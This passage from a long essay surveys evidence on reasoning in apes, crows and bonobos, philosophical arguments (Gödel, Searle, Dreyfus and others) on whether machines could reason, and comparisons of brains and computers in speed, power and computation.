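Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next (high for food, zero for a piece of laboratory equipment), w′ is the value that the same thing has acquired through learning, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose food is worth 1, α is 0.5 and every learned value starts at zero. On the first training trial, the ape takes the tube, uses it at the apparatus and gets food, so the apparatus acquires a value of 0.5. On the second trial, the tube leads to an apparatus that already has value, so the value of taking the tube rises to 0.25. After the third trial, it is 0.5. The useless objects never lead to food, so the value of taking them stays at zero.

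In the model, the chance of each choice grows exponentially with its value. If we set the parameter that controls exploration to 4, the simulated ape takes the tube over the three useless objects 71% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The length of the wait makes no difference. The simulated ape takes the tube because that choice has gained value, without planning to come back.

Lind simulated both studies and reproduced their main patterns. He concludes only that associative learning could fully account for the results, which is weaker than showing that it does. He also assumes that the animals already know how to hold on to objects and find their way between rooms. To rule out his explanation, experimenters would need a task in which the best tool varies, so that no tool is always the attractive one. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and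 colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment closer to this. Crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Boeckle and colleagues conclude that the birds planned for a specific event. But the crows had learned this sequence of steps beforehand, and a more elaborate associative learner could have linked the sight of each apparatus to its tool.

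The strongest evidence that birds rely on more than associative learning comes from newly hatched chicks. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, notes that chicks with no relevant experience will walk away from a desired object to get around a barrier. They cannot have learned to do that from rewards, but this does not establish whether the behavior is reasoning or a useful instinct.

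Lind also points out that animal behaviour researchers often dismiss associative learning as too crude to explain anything clever, while AI researchers credit closely related methods with beating human masters at Go and chess. If associative learning can produce such results in a program, calling an animal's behaviour associative does not show that it is unintelligent.

### What bonobo calls show

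None of the experiments so far needed an animal to communicate, but many philosophers have tied reason to language. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) looked for compositionality, the ability to combine meaningful elements into larger meaningful structures, in the calls of wild bonobos. Linguists call a combination trivial if its meaning is just the sum of its parts, as in "red diamond" (something that is both red and a diamond), and nontrivial if one part modifies the other, as in "fake diamond" (something that is not a diamond).

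Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* describes how Mélissa Berthet spent five months studying bonobos in a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each of 700 recordings, she noted some 300 details of the context, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. Her team then placed each call on a map of meaning, where calls made in similar circumstances lie close together. A "peep" seems to mean something like "I would like to", and a "whistle" something like "let's stay together". Four combinations of calls were compositional, three of them nontrivially. Bonobos use the peep-whistle, for example, in delicate social situations such as sex and displays of dominance.

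The linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggests that the combinations may instead be like idioms, whose meanings are unrelated to their parts. Berthet and her colleagues think this unlikely, because the combined calls lie near their components on the map. The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips objects that even bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, seem to meet most of the method's criteria. A playback experiment, in which researchers play a recording and watch how bonobos respond, would at least show whether listeners understand the combinations. Simon Townsend, one of the study's leaders, describes them as orders of magnitude less complex than human language. Combining two calls falls far short of giving the open-ended replies in Descartes's first test, and it is not evidence that a bonobo can state a reason.

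### Seeing the same role in different things

No other species has produced algebra, courts or cookbooks, and psychologists disagree about what humans have that explains the difference. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that animals perceive relations between things, but that only humans can reinterpret those relations as cases of a more abstract structure in which each thing has a role. For example, a person can see that a dam and a nightclub bouncer, which look nothing alike, both hold something back until it is time to let it through. Penn and his colleagues think this one difference appears in tool use, social life and language.

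On their view, matching AA to BB is not a real analogy, since an animal could do it by comparing how varied each pair looks. They predict that animals will succeed when the right and wrong answers differ in some perceptible quantity, and fail when the answers differ only in roles.

The psychologist David Premack and his colleagues reported an apparent counterexample in the early 1980s. They found that Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic symbols, could complete analogies between household objects, such as judging that a can opener goes with a tin as a key goes with a lock. Penn and his colleagues doubted that she was comparing roles, because in later work she seemed to solve analogies between geometric figures by matching the number of features that changed. That method would not explain her choice of the can opener, but she might have linked it to tins after watching people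 open them.

Premack also thought their theory was wrong about what sets humans apart. In *Why Humans Are Unique* (2010), he argued that each animal ability is an adaptation for a single goal or activity, while human abilities can serve any goal. Meerkats, for instance, teach their pups to handle scorpions by bringing them disabled ones, but nobody has seen them teach anything unrelated to food, whereas human parents teach knots, manners and long division. Premack's theory therefore predicts that animals may have quite sophisticated abilities that they can't use for anything else. The crows are a problem for this theory, because matching cards by the relation between two shapes serves no obvious purpose in a crow's life.

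Symbols help with reasoning about relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), review evidence that chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" learn relational matching more easily than those without, and that children under four succeed when they have a word for the relation. Premack proposed that only an animal with a symbol system could do relational matching, but the crows and baboons are evidence against that. A token probably helps by turning a relation into an object, so that a chimpanzee that labels AA and BB with the same token only has to compare two tokens.

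### Learning from other people

Another proposal is that young humans are far better than apes at learning from others, but not much better at thinking on their own. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. In the social tasks, the participants had to copy a solution, use a pointing gesture or work out what someone was trying to do.

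| Average correct | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, though they should have led on both sets if humans simply had more general intelligence from the start. Herrmann and her colleagues inferred that children begin with special skills for learning from others, and that culture supplies most of the rest. Their account predicts that the human lead will appear first in social tasks and only later in others. It can also explain how a modest early advantage becomes a vast one, since skills accumulate over generations if the young copy faithfully enough.

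However, the comparison was not quite fair. The experimenters were human, so only the apes had to read another species' gestures. Children of that age have also had over two years of practice with pointing, speech and adults who want to show them things. A fair test would have chimpanzees demonstrate the solutions to other chimpanzees.

The work on belief revision gives the cultural account some independent support. Apes respond more strongly to conflicting physical evidence than to a companion's disagreement, while young children do the reverse, according to *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*. Hanna Schleihauf told Scientific American that humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons." The chimpanzees in the 2026 experiment seem to have considered what a competitor had seen, but they could not ask it why it made its choice or tell it that the rattling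 object was only a stone.

### An inner language for shapes

In *Symbols and Mental Programs* (2022), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues propose that humans are special because they can store patterns as short programs made of symbols. They think people have several inner languages for these programs, including ones for geometry, music and number, and that spoken language is only one product of this ability. A square can be stored as "draw a line, turn 90 degrees, repeat four times", which is shorter than a list of its corners' positions. An irregular four-sided figure has no such short description. If the proposal is right, people should find shapes with short programs easier to recognise and remember, even when those shapes have as much visual detail as others, and other animals should not show this advantage.

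Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene, Fagot and others tested this in *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity in Humans and Baboons* (2021). The task was to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures on a screen. Five were the same shape at different sizes and angles, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The researchers used eleven basic shapes, from the square through rectangles and parallelograms to figures with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles. They always moved the corner by the same amount, so the error was visually the same size in every shape.

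People were much better at finding the odd shape among four-sided figures when the figures were regular. French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia who had not been to school all showed this effect, so geometry lessons cannot be the cause. Baboons learned to find the odd one out among ordinary pictures, but even after extensive training they did no better with regular four-sided figures than with irregular ones.

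The researchers gave the same problems to convolutional neural networks trained to label photographs. These networks detect small patterns in an image and combine them layer by layer into larger ones. Their mistakes resembled the baboons', not people's. A model that listed exact properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, fitted the human results far better. Sablé-Meyer and his colleagues suggested that people see shapes in two ways, one that they share with baboons and another that uses symbols.

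Later neural networks weaken the argument that the effect requires symbols. In 2023, Declan Campbell, Sreejan Kumar and others obtained the effect from a network whose design forced it to work with relations between items. In *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024), they tested large models trained on far more images and found that these also handled geometric shapes in a more human way, although nobody had built geometric symbols into them. Dehaene could reply that the networks learned something equivalent to symbols, or that they picked up the human preference from pictures full of buildings, screens and diagrams. Researchers could test the second reply by training a large network only on natural scenes.

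The claim that only humans show the regularity effect also looks doubtful. In *Crows Recognize Geometric Regularity* (2025), Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that carrion crows trained to pick the odd one out among six arbitrary shapes could immediately do the same with four-sided figures. The crows did better with regular figures, without having learned to. Crows are much more distantly related to us than baboons are, so either something like a geometric language evolved twice or the effect has another cause, such as a visual system tuned to symmetry. Either way, the effect is no longer a good sign of a uniquely human ability, although people may still have inner languages that crows lack.

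### More capacity, no special faculty

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that humans can process more information than other animals, and that this is enough to explain the other differences without any one special ability. They define information capacity as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They link it to the number and density of nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. This would also explain why crows do so well, since their nerve cells are packed about as densely as those of monkeys.

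More memory capacity could make new kinds of thought possible. A learner that can hold only three items sees ABA and has no reason to suspect a pattern, while one that can hold four sees ABAB and can notice the repetition. In one computer model, a learner with room for fewer than four or five items could do little better than memorise what it saw, because a rule was rarely shorter than the sequence. Analogies also need four items, two in each pair. Computer science offers a stricter version of the point. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether an arbitrarily long row of a's is followed by an equally long row of b's, because it eventually runs out of memory to keep count, but a machine whose memory grows with the row can.

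The theory predicts that humans will be ahead even on tasks with no language, social content or geometry in them, and there is good evidence for this. In one such task, finding the odd object among three, monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208, while children aged three to five took 203 on average. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In a test of telling sequences apart, people reached 90% after 30 trials and macaques after 400. None of the other theories gives a reason to expect gaps like these. Cultural learning would not explain why chimpanzees are faster than monkeys, though it might explain the children's lead if they have already learned from adults how to approach a puzzle.

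Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a project that raised a bonobo and a child with similar exposure to language. Over nine months when both were about two years old, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. Yet the bonobo had some grasp of word order, because he understood the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water. He had trouble with requests for two things at once, such as the peas and the sweet potatoes, which looks more like a limit on how much he could hold in mind than a lack of grammar. The ability to learn hierarchical patterns also seems to differ by degree. People in the Amazon and in the United States readily treated sequences of symbols as nested, like brackets within brackets. Macaques did so only after extra training, and children with better working memory did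 so more than other children.

The theory has two weaknesses. First, "capacity" may not be a single thing. People lose items from memory about three times more slowly than monkeys, but by one estimate they can store fifty times as many pictures as baboons, and trained chimpanzees come close to people at recalling briefly flashed numerals. Because the tests use different scales, these results neither rule out a common cause nor show that there is one. Second, the theory is hard to test, because capacity is difficult to measure directly, as Cantlon and Piantadosi accept. Until someone can measure it, a defender can explain any failure as too little capacity and any success as enough.

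The other weakness is that the toddlers in Herrmann's study were no better than chimpanzees at physical tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that human capacity pulls ahead from about the age of three, and that social learning demands more capacity because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching, but only children of three and four learned the three-stage solution. Limited capacity explains why apes struggle to copy long sequences, but it less easily explains why they struggle to follow a pointing finger, which contains very little information. The cultural account explains this better. The two accounts are compatible, because a species could have evolved both a larger capacity and a stronger interest in what others are trying to show it.

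Engelmann's team is now repeating the belief-revision experiments with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and human children, and the theories predict different results. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, each species should fail once it has to keep too many clues in mind, and its score on a plain memory test should predict that limit. The cultural account predicts that children will stand out mainly when another person supplies the clue. If Penn and his colleagues are right, an animal may cope with stones and pictures of apples, whose effects it can see and hear, but it should not recognise a false rattle and a false picture as the same trick.

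## Is there a reason in principle why a machine could not reason?

Crows, chimpanzees and people all think with living nerve cells, while a computer follows a program. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that nothing that follows a program could ever reason, however well it was designed. Nearly all their arguments concern what a machine could do or be, not how fast it could learn.

### The case that a machine could reason

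In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine, the universal machine, could do the work of any other whose description was written on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal too, apart from their limited memory. So if reasoning can be done step by step by following a finite set of exact rules, any general computer with enough time and memory could do it.

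Some reasoning clearly fits this description. A short program can take the sentences "if it rained, the road is wet" and "it rained" and write "the road is wet". If we delete "it rained", the program writes nothing. It writes the conclusion only when the information supports it, though it handles just this one pattern of argument.

It is not certain that rules could reproduce all human reasoning. The usual argument that they could is that the brain is a physical system, and physicists know of nothing in it that a computer could not simulate to any desired accuracy. Nobody has proved that such a simulation is possible, and it might be too slow to be practical. Someone who doubts that machines could reason can deny that rules could reproduce human reasoning, deny that a machine following them would really be reasoning, or accept both and argue that nobody could build the machine.

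### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that rules could reproduce human reasoning. He based his argument on a theorem about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and exact rules for deriving further statements. A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, a sentence G that means, in effect, "this system cannot prove this sentence". Suppose the system did prove G. Proofs can be checked by arithmetic, so the system could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

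Lucas's argument then runs as follows:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are those that some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce G for that system.
3. A human mind can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no machine can do everything a human mind can do.

An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but the new system would have its own G. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he finds something it cannot do. Turing had already objected that beating one machine is a petty triumph, since another machine could supply the missing answer. Lucas replies that he is trying to show only that no single machine is the same as a mind, not that minds are superior.

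The argument's weak point is its claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel proved only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine could prove that conditional statement too. To go further than the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent. If the machine is meant to model her mind, she has to know that her own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she can't prove hers either.

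Lucas knew that his argument needed the premise that human reasoning is consistent. He argues that human contradictions are mistakes rather than policy, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He adds that we have to assume we are consistent if we are to think at all, but having to assume this does not make it true. Lucas himself mentions that set theory, in its original intuitive form, turned out to contain contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* cites another case of misplaced confidence among mathematicians, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which nobody found the error until 1890.

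The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He claimed that we could not be relying on rules whose validity we were unable to see. Putnam (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, answered that a program that matched our mathematical ability might be as long as the New York telephone book, so that we could read every line without understanding the whole well enough to know that it was sound, meaning that it proved only truths. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had similarly concluded from Lucas's argument that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one.

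Penrose has a second argument that avoids this reply. Suppose I know that I am a certain formal system, F. I also know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound and remains sound if I add the true statement "I am F" to it. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But I am now the enlarged system, which cannot prove that sentence. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that I am not F.

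Chalmers shows that the premise "I know that I am sound" leads to a contradiction without any assumption about machines. Gödel's method also yields a sentence that means "I do not believe this sentence". A thinker who is certain of her own consistency could reason that if she believed the sentence, she would also believe that she believed it, which contradicts it. Since she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe it. But that is what the sentence means, so she believes it after all and has contradicted herself. She needs only basic arithmetic, simple logic and knowledge of her own beliefs to reach this contradiction. The false premise is therefore her certainty about herself, and Penrose did not need to attribute the contradiction to the idea that she is a machine.

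Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count. Putnam points out that a program can also withdraw earlier claims, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such a program because the claims it never withdraws may not match what any fixed set of rules could prove. Lucas holds that a fallible, self-correcting machine would still be subject to the theorem, but his argument covers only machines whose accepted statements a fixed procedure could list.

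The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail. Gödel himself drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody could ever solve. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorems did not prove it.

### Can a physical process add?

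The philosopher James Ross argued that a machine would not be reasoning even if it gave all the right answers. Feser (2013), who defends the argument, summarizes it as follows: all formal thinking is determinate, no physical process is determinate, and so no formal thinking is a physical process. Formal thinking, such as adding or deducing, is determinate if there is a fact about which rule the thinker is using.

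Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, takes his main example from Saul Kripke, who invented a function called "quus". If *x* and *y* are both below 57, *x* quus *y* is the same as *x* + *y*. Otherwise the answer is 5. A calculator that has only handled numbers below 57 has given correct answers for both functions. We could test it on 60 + 60, but another function might differ from addition only for numbers the calculator won't reach before it wears out. Ross thinks that no physical fact about the calculator, known or unknown, makes it add rather than follow one of these rival functions. He thinks a person who is really adding, by contrast, is doing something that would give the right sum in every possible case.

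One reply is that a machine's construction matters as well as its answers. A calculator that computed quus would need some part that responded differently to numbers of 57 or more, and an engineer could check that an ordinary calculator has no such part. Ross answers that rival functions will fit any mechanism, however closely we examine it. He accepts that a falling stone also fits some rival law as well as it fits the usual one. His argument then depends on a doubt about every regularity in nature, and has little to do with computers.

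Another reply is that people only approximate addition too. Ross objects that anyone who says this must be able to define addition, which already requires a thought that is definitely about addition. This is a good answer to people who deny that we have definite thoughts, but it does not explain how an immaterial mind could have them. Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, who have also done only a finite number of sums. If Ross says that an immaterial thought is simply about addition, with no further explanation, his opponents can say the same of a physical thought.

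Ross says machines get our results "perhaps even more reliably than we do", but he compares a machine's adding to a puppet's walking. In 2026, Feser used the argument to answer a comment in *Nature* that credited current AI with human-level intelligence. He was therefore disputing whether such systems think, and his position is compatible with any test score they might achieve.

### The Chinese room

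In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle presents the Chinese room thought experiment, in which he imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes back answers a native speaker could have written. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he does not understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

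Searle later set the argument out more formally. He argued that programs work on symbols by their shape alone, that minds understand what symbols mean, and that handling shapes is not enough to produce understanding. He concluded that a program by itself is not enough to make a mind. He still thought a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he thought an artificial system with the same causal powers could understand.

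The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, so that he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But he could then tell a joke in Chinese and be unable to explain in English what was funny. One might reasonably say that two systems share his head and that he can speak for only one of them.

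We also have reason to distrust our intuition about the room, because we picture a man with a stack of cards. In a typical language model with 100 billion weights, each weight takes part in about one multiplication for every token. At one multiplication a second, a man would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. We have no experience of anything like that process, so our feeling that it involves no understanding is weak evidence. Searle could fairly answer that speed makes no difference to a point of principle. His example shows that a good conversation does not amount to understanding by definition, but it does not show that understanding is absent.

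The dispute also matters less for reasoning than for understanding. Suppose someone passes a note into the room, written in Chinese, saying that a train has been cancelled, and the room's advice about how to reach Beijing changes accordingly. The advice then depends on the evidence, whether or not anything in the room knows what a train is.

### Bodies and meanings

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus predicted that the rule-based AI of his day would not achieve general intelligence. He argued that people find their way in the world through bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody can write down as a list of facts and rules. A person who hears that a friend is in hospital knows at once which facts are relevant, but a program would have to search through all its facts, and would need more rules to tell it which rules to apply.

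Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. Neural networks avoid his original objection because nobody has to write out the knowledge they use, and he later took them more seriously. He still doubted that a network would generalise as we do unless it had a body and needs like ours, because our needs determine which similarities matter to us. Language models now pick out the relevant facts in many everyday situations without a body, probably because people's writing reflects what matters to them. That counts against the claim that a machine needs a body to handle common sense in conversation. It does not show whether a machine could learn to carry a tray through a crowded room in the same way.

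The linguist Emily Bender makes a related argument about language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends. They argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what words mean, because it encounters only the words. In 2026 Bender maintained that language models handle form without meaning.

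Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The other person is then attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. When they gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an early language model, it produced useless replies. Current models usually offer sensible advice, so the example no longer supports a prediction of failure.

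The claim about meaning could still be true, but many current models are not trained on text alone. Developers also train them on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether their code runs, all of which connect words to something other than text. Text itself carries a good deal of information about the world. People blind from birth learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue. Putnam pointed out that he could talk about elms although he could not tell one from a beech, because other speakers could. Bender can reply that blind people and Putnam already understood language through dealing with other people. Whether a model's much more limited links to the world are enough for it to understand language may be a matter of degree.

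### Could anyone build it?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly accepts that any universal computer could think as we do if time and memory did not matter. But he argues that they do matter, because a thought that arrives too late may be useless or fatal. He concludes that two systems can think alike in real time only if they are made of equivalent material, and that very human-like thought requires something very like human tissue.

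Kelly is right that slowness can make a machine useless, but his conclusion does not follow. A mobile phone can run games written for an old console in real time, even though its chip has a quite different design, because it is fast enough to do the extra work of imitating the console's chip. To show that silicon could not imitate a brain in real time, Kelly would need to estimate how much computation the brain's work requires, and he gives no estimate. Even if his argument succeeded, it would show only that machines could not think *like* us. He claims separately that every mind must trade some abilities for others, but he still expects machines to solve problems that we cannot, and calls their "alienness" their chief asset.

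In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, but argue mathematically that no one could produce a human-like system by training it on data. They imagine an engineer who can draw on as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and who must find a program of limited size that matches people's behaviour even slightly better than chance. They prove that no practical method can be guaranteed to find one, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong.

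They use "practical" to mean that the time required does not grow exponentially as situations become more complex. If each extra bit of description doubled the work, a situation described in 30 bits would take about a billion steps and one described in 60 bits about a billion billion, so the work would soon be too much even for faster computers.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy replies that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns designed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and it may have regularities that make it much easier to learn. A valid proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to exclude those regularities. It would also have to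 account for a learner's inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data over others.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The proof uses no particular fact about people, so similar reasoning would seem to rule out learning to recognise handwritten digits, which neural networks have done well for decades. Van Rooij and her colleagues could still be right that human behaviour is too hard to learn from data, but they would need evidence about human behaviour to show it.

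### What each argument would rule out

| Argument | What a machine could not do if the argument were sound | Would it limit performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Match everything human mathematicians could prove | Yes |
| Ross and Feser | Have thoughts with a definite logical form | No |
| Searle | Understand merely because it runs a program | No |
| Dreyfus, on rule-based programs | Cope with everyday situations | Yes |
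| Dreyfus, on neural networks | Generalise as people do without a similar body and needs | Yes, where success depends on human judgements of relevance |
| Bender | Learn meaning from text alone | Only if the task requires a grasp of meaning |
| Kelly | Think like a human at human speed without similar tissue | No, because it might succeed by thinking differently |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Acquire human-like behaviour from data in a practical amount of time | Yes, for machines that developers train in this way |

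*Shadows of the Mind*, a London Review of Books review of Penrose's book, goes too far in claiming that his argument implies no computer could ever imitate human conversation well enough to pass Turing's test. Everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so some program could print it all, as the philosopher David Boyer noted in reply to Lucas. Lucas answered that he was concerned with what a person *could* do, not with what she did. On that reading, even a sound version of his argument would not rule out a machine passing any particular examination.

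Ross and Searle could accept that a machine got a perfect score on a test and still hold their views. In Searle's thought experiment, the man in the room answers every question correctly. So nobody can use their arguments to predict that a machine will fail a test.

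## How do brains and computers differ as physical systems?

Kevin Kelly claimed that only something very like human tissue could think like a person at human speed, but he did not say how much computation a brain performs. Researchers have tried to estimate this, and have measured most of the other quantities used to compare brains and computers. These quantities limit what a system can do now and how fast it can learn. But a very powerful computer can run a useless program, so none of them measures intelligence.

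### Size, speed, memory and reliability

The total number of neurons in a brain is a poor guide to intelligence. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. They had dissolved the brains into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. They later found about three times as many neurons in an African elephant, but 98% of those were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

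Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, which influence other neurons through connections called synapses. The review *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares these with the parts of AI hardware and is the source of most of the brain figures in the table. The range for the largest current models comes from *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026). The B200 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres.

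| Quantity | Human brain | AI hardware and models |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 86 billion neurons | 208 billion transistors on a B200 |
| Adjustable connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹¹ to 10¹² weights in the largest models |
| Signalling rate | 0.7 spikes a second on average, about 1,000 at most | Billions of clock cycles a second |
| Conduction speed | Up to 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second |
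| Power | 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for a B200 |
| Memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | Up to 288 gigabytes in the largest of 170 AI processors that Olin-Ammentorp compares |

The memory estimate for the brain assumes that each synapse can store 4.7 bits, based on how finely synapses vary in size. This is an upper limit, because not every combination of synapse strengths would make a working brain. AMD has announced chips for 2026 with 432 gigabytes of memory each, which is still less than a hundredth of the lower estimate. Operators can link many chips, but moving weights between memory and processor takes time and energy, whereas a synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it.

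Digital hardware performs individual operations much more reliably than the brain does. A synapse releases its chemical signal only some of the time, while a computer can repeat a calculation exactly and correct most stray errors. Brains cope better with some kinds of damage, because surviving neurons can rewire themselves and restore part of a lost function (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*). However, an engineer can replace a broken chip and reload the model's weights, while surgeons cannot replace and restore brain tissue lost to a stroke in this way.

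### Crossing 15 centimetres and spending 20 watts

Signals travel much faster in computers than in brains. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ishikawa, 2025) gives a speed of 120 metres a second for human nerves, which applies to the fastest fibres in the body. At that speed, a signal would cross a 15 cm brain in 1.25 milliseconds. Many fibres inside the brain are thinner and conduct at 10 metres a second or less, so a signal on one of them would take at least 15 milliseconds. In a computer of the same length, a signal at two thirds of the speed of light would take 0.75 nanoseconds, which is at least 20 million times faster than on those thinner fibres.

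In practice the speed gap is smaller, because computers also spend time on steps such as fetching a number from an AI chip's main memory, which takes several hundred nanoseconds. Still, a signal can travel 3,000 km through optical fibre in 15 milliseconds, so it can pass between computers in Madrid and Berlin in less time than between the front and back of a brain. An artificial system could therefore be far larger than a head without its parts taking longer to communicate than those of a brain.

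The brain uses 20 watts and handles an estimated 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, based on the number of synapses multiplied by their average firing rate. Nvidia rates its B200 chip at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, or about 9 × 10¹³ for every 20 watts it uses. The two figures are close, but a synaptic event involves chemistry that a multiplication leaves out.

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy per word. A person who talks at 200 words a minute uses 20 × 60 ÷ 200, or 6 joules of brain energy per word, even if we count everything else the brain is doing at the time. Language models running on recent Nvidia chips typically use less, not counting the cost of training them. However, they achieve this only by serving many users at once. The energy per token is roughly

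E(b) = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests the chip handles together, m is the energy to calculate one token and k is the energy to load the weights. With invented values of 1 joule for m and 30 joules for k, a token would cost 31 joules for a single user and 2 joules each for 30 users. The brain needs no such crowd to be efficient.

### How much computation does a brain perform?

Published estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. *Artificial Stupidity* cites one of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, scaled up from what a robot needs to detect edges in an image, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's upper limit of about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

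In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used several methods to estimate an answer. One method assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. Multiplying these gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

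Much of the range comes from uncertainty about how much biological detail matters. Patel and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce the behaviour of a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, with an artificial network. The network needed five to eight hidden layers, but only one when the researchers removed the effects of one kind of receptor from the neuron. If thinking depends on what these receptors do, a computer may need many operations where a simpler model has one. If it doesn't, a program could leave them out, as a flight simulator leaves out individual air molecules.

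Physics limits how many bits a brain can rewrite per second, because erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain could rewrite at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, according to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026). Real neurons use far more energy per bit, so the brain's actual rate must be much lower.

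A single B200 chip exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, at least in low-precision operations, but reaching 10²¹ operations a second would take more than 200,000 of them. To defend his claim about speed, Kelly would have to show that the brain performs a number of operations per second near or above the top of the range. Even a chip that matches the brain's computing power can't match its abilities unless someone finds the right program.

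### Ten bits a second

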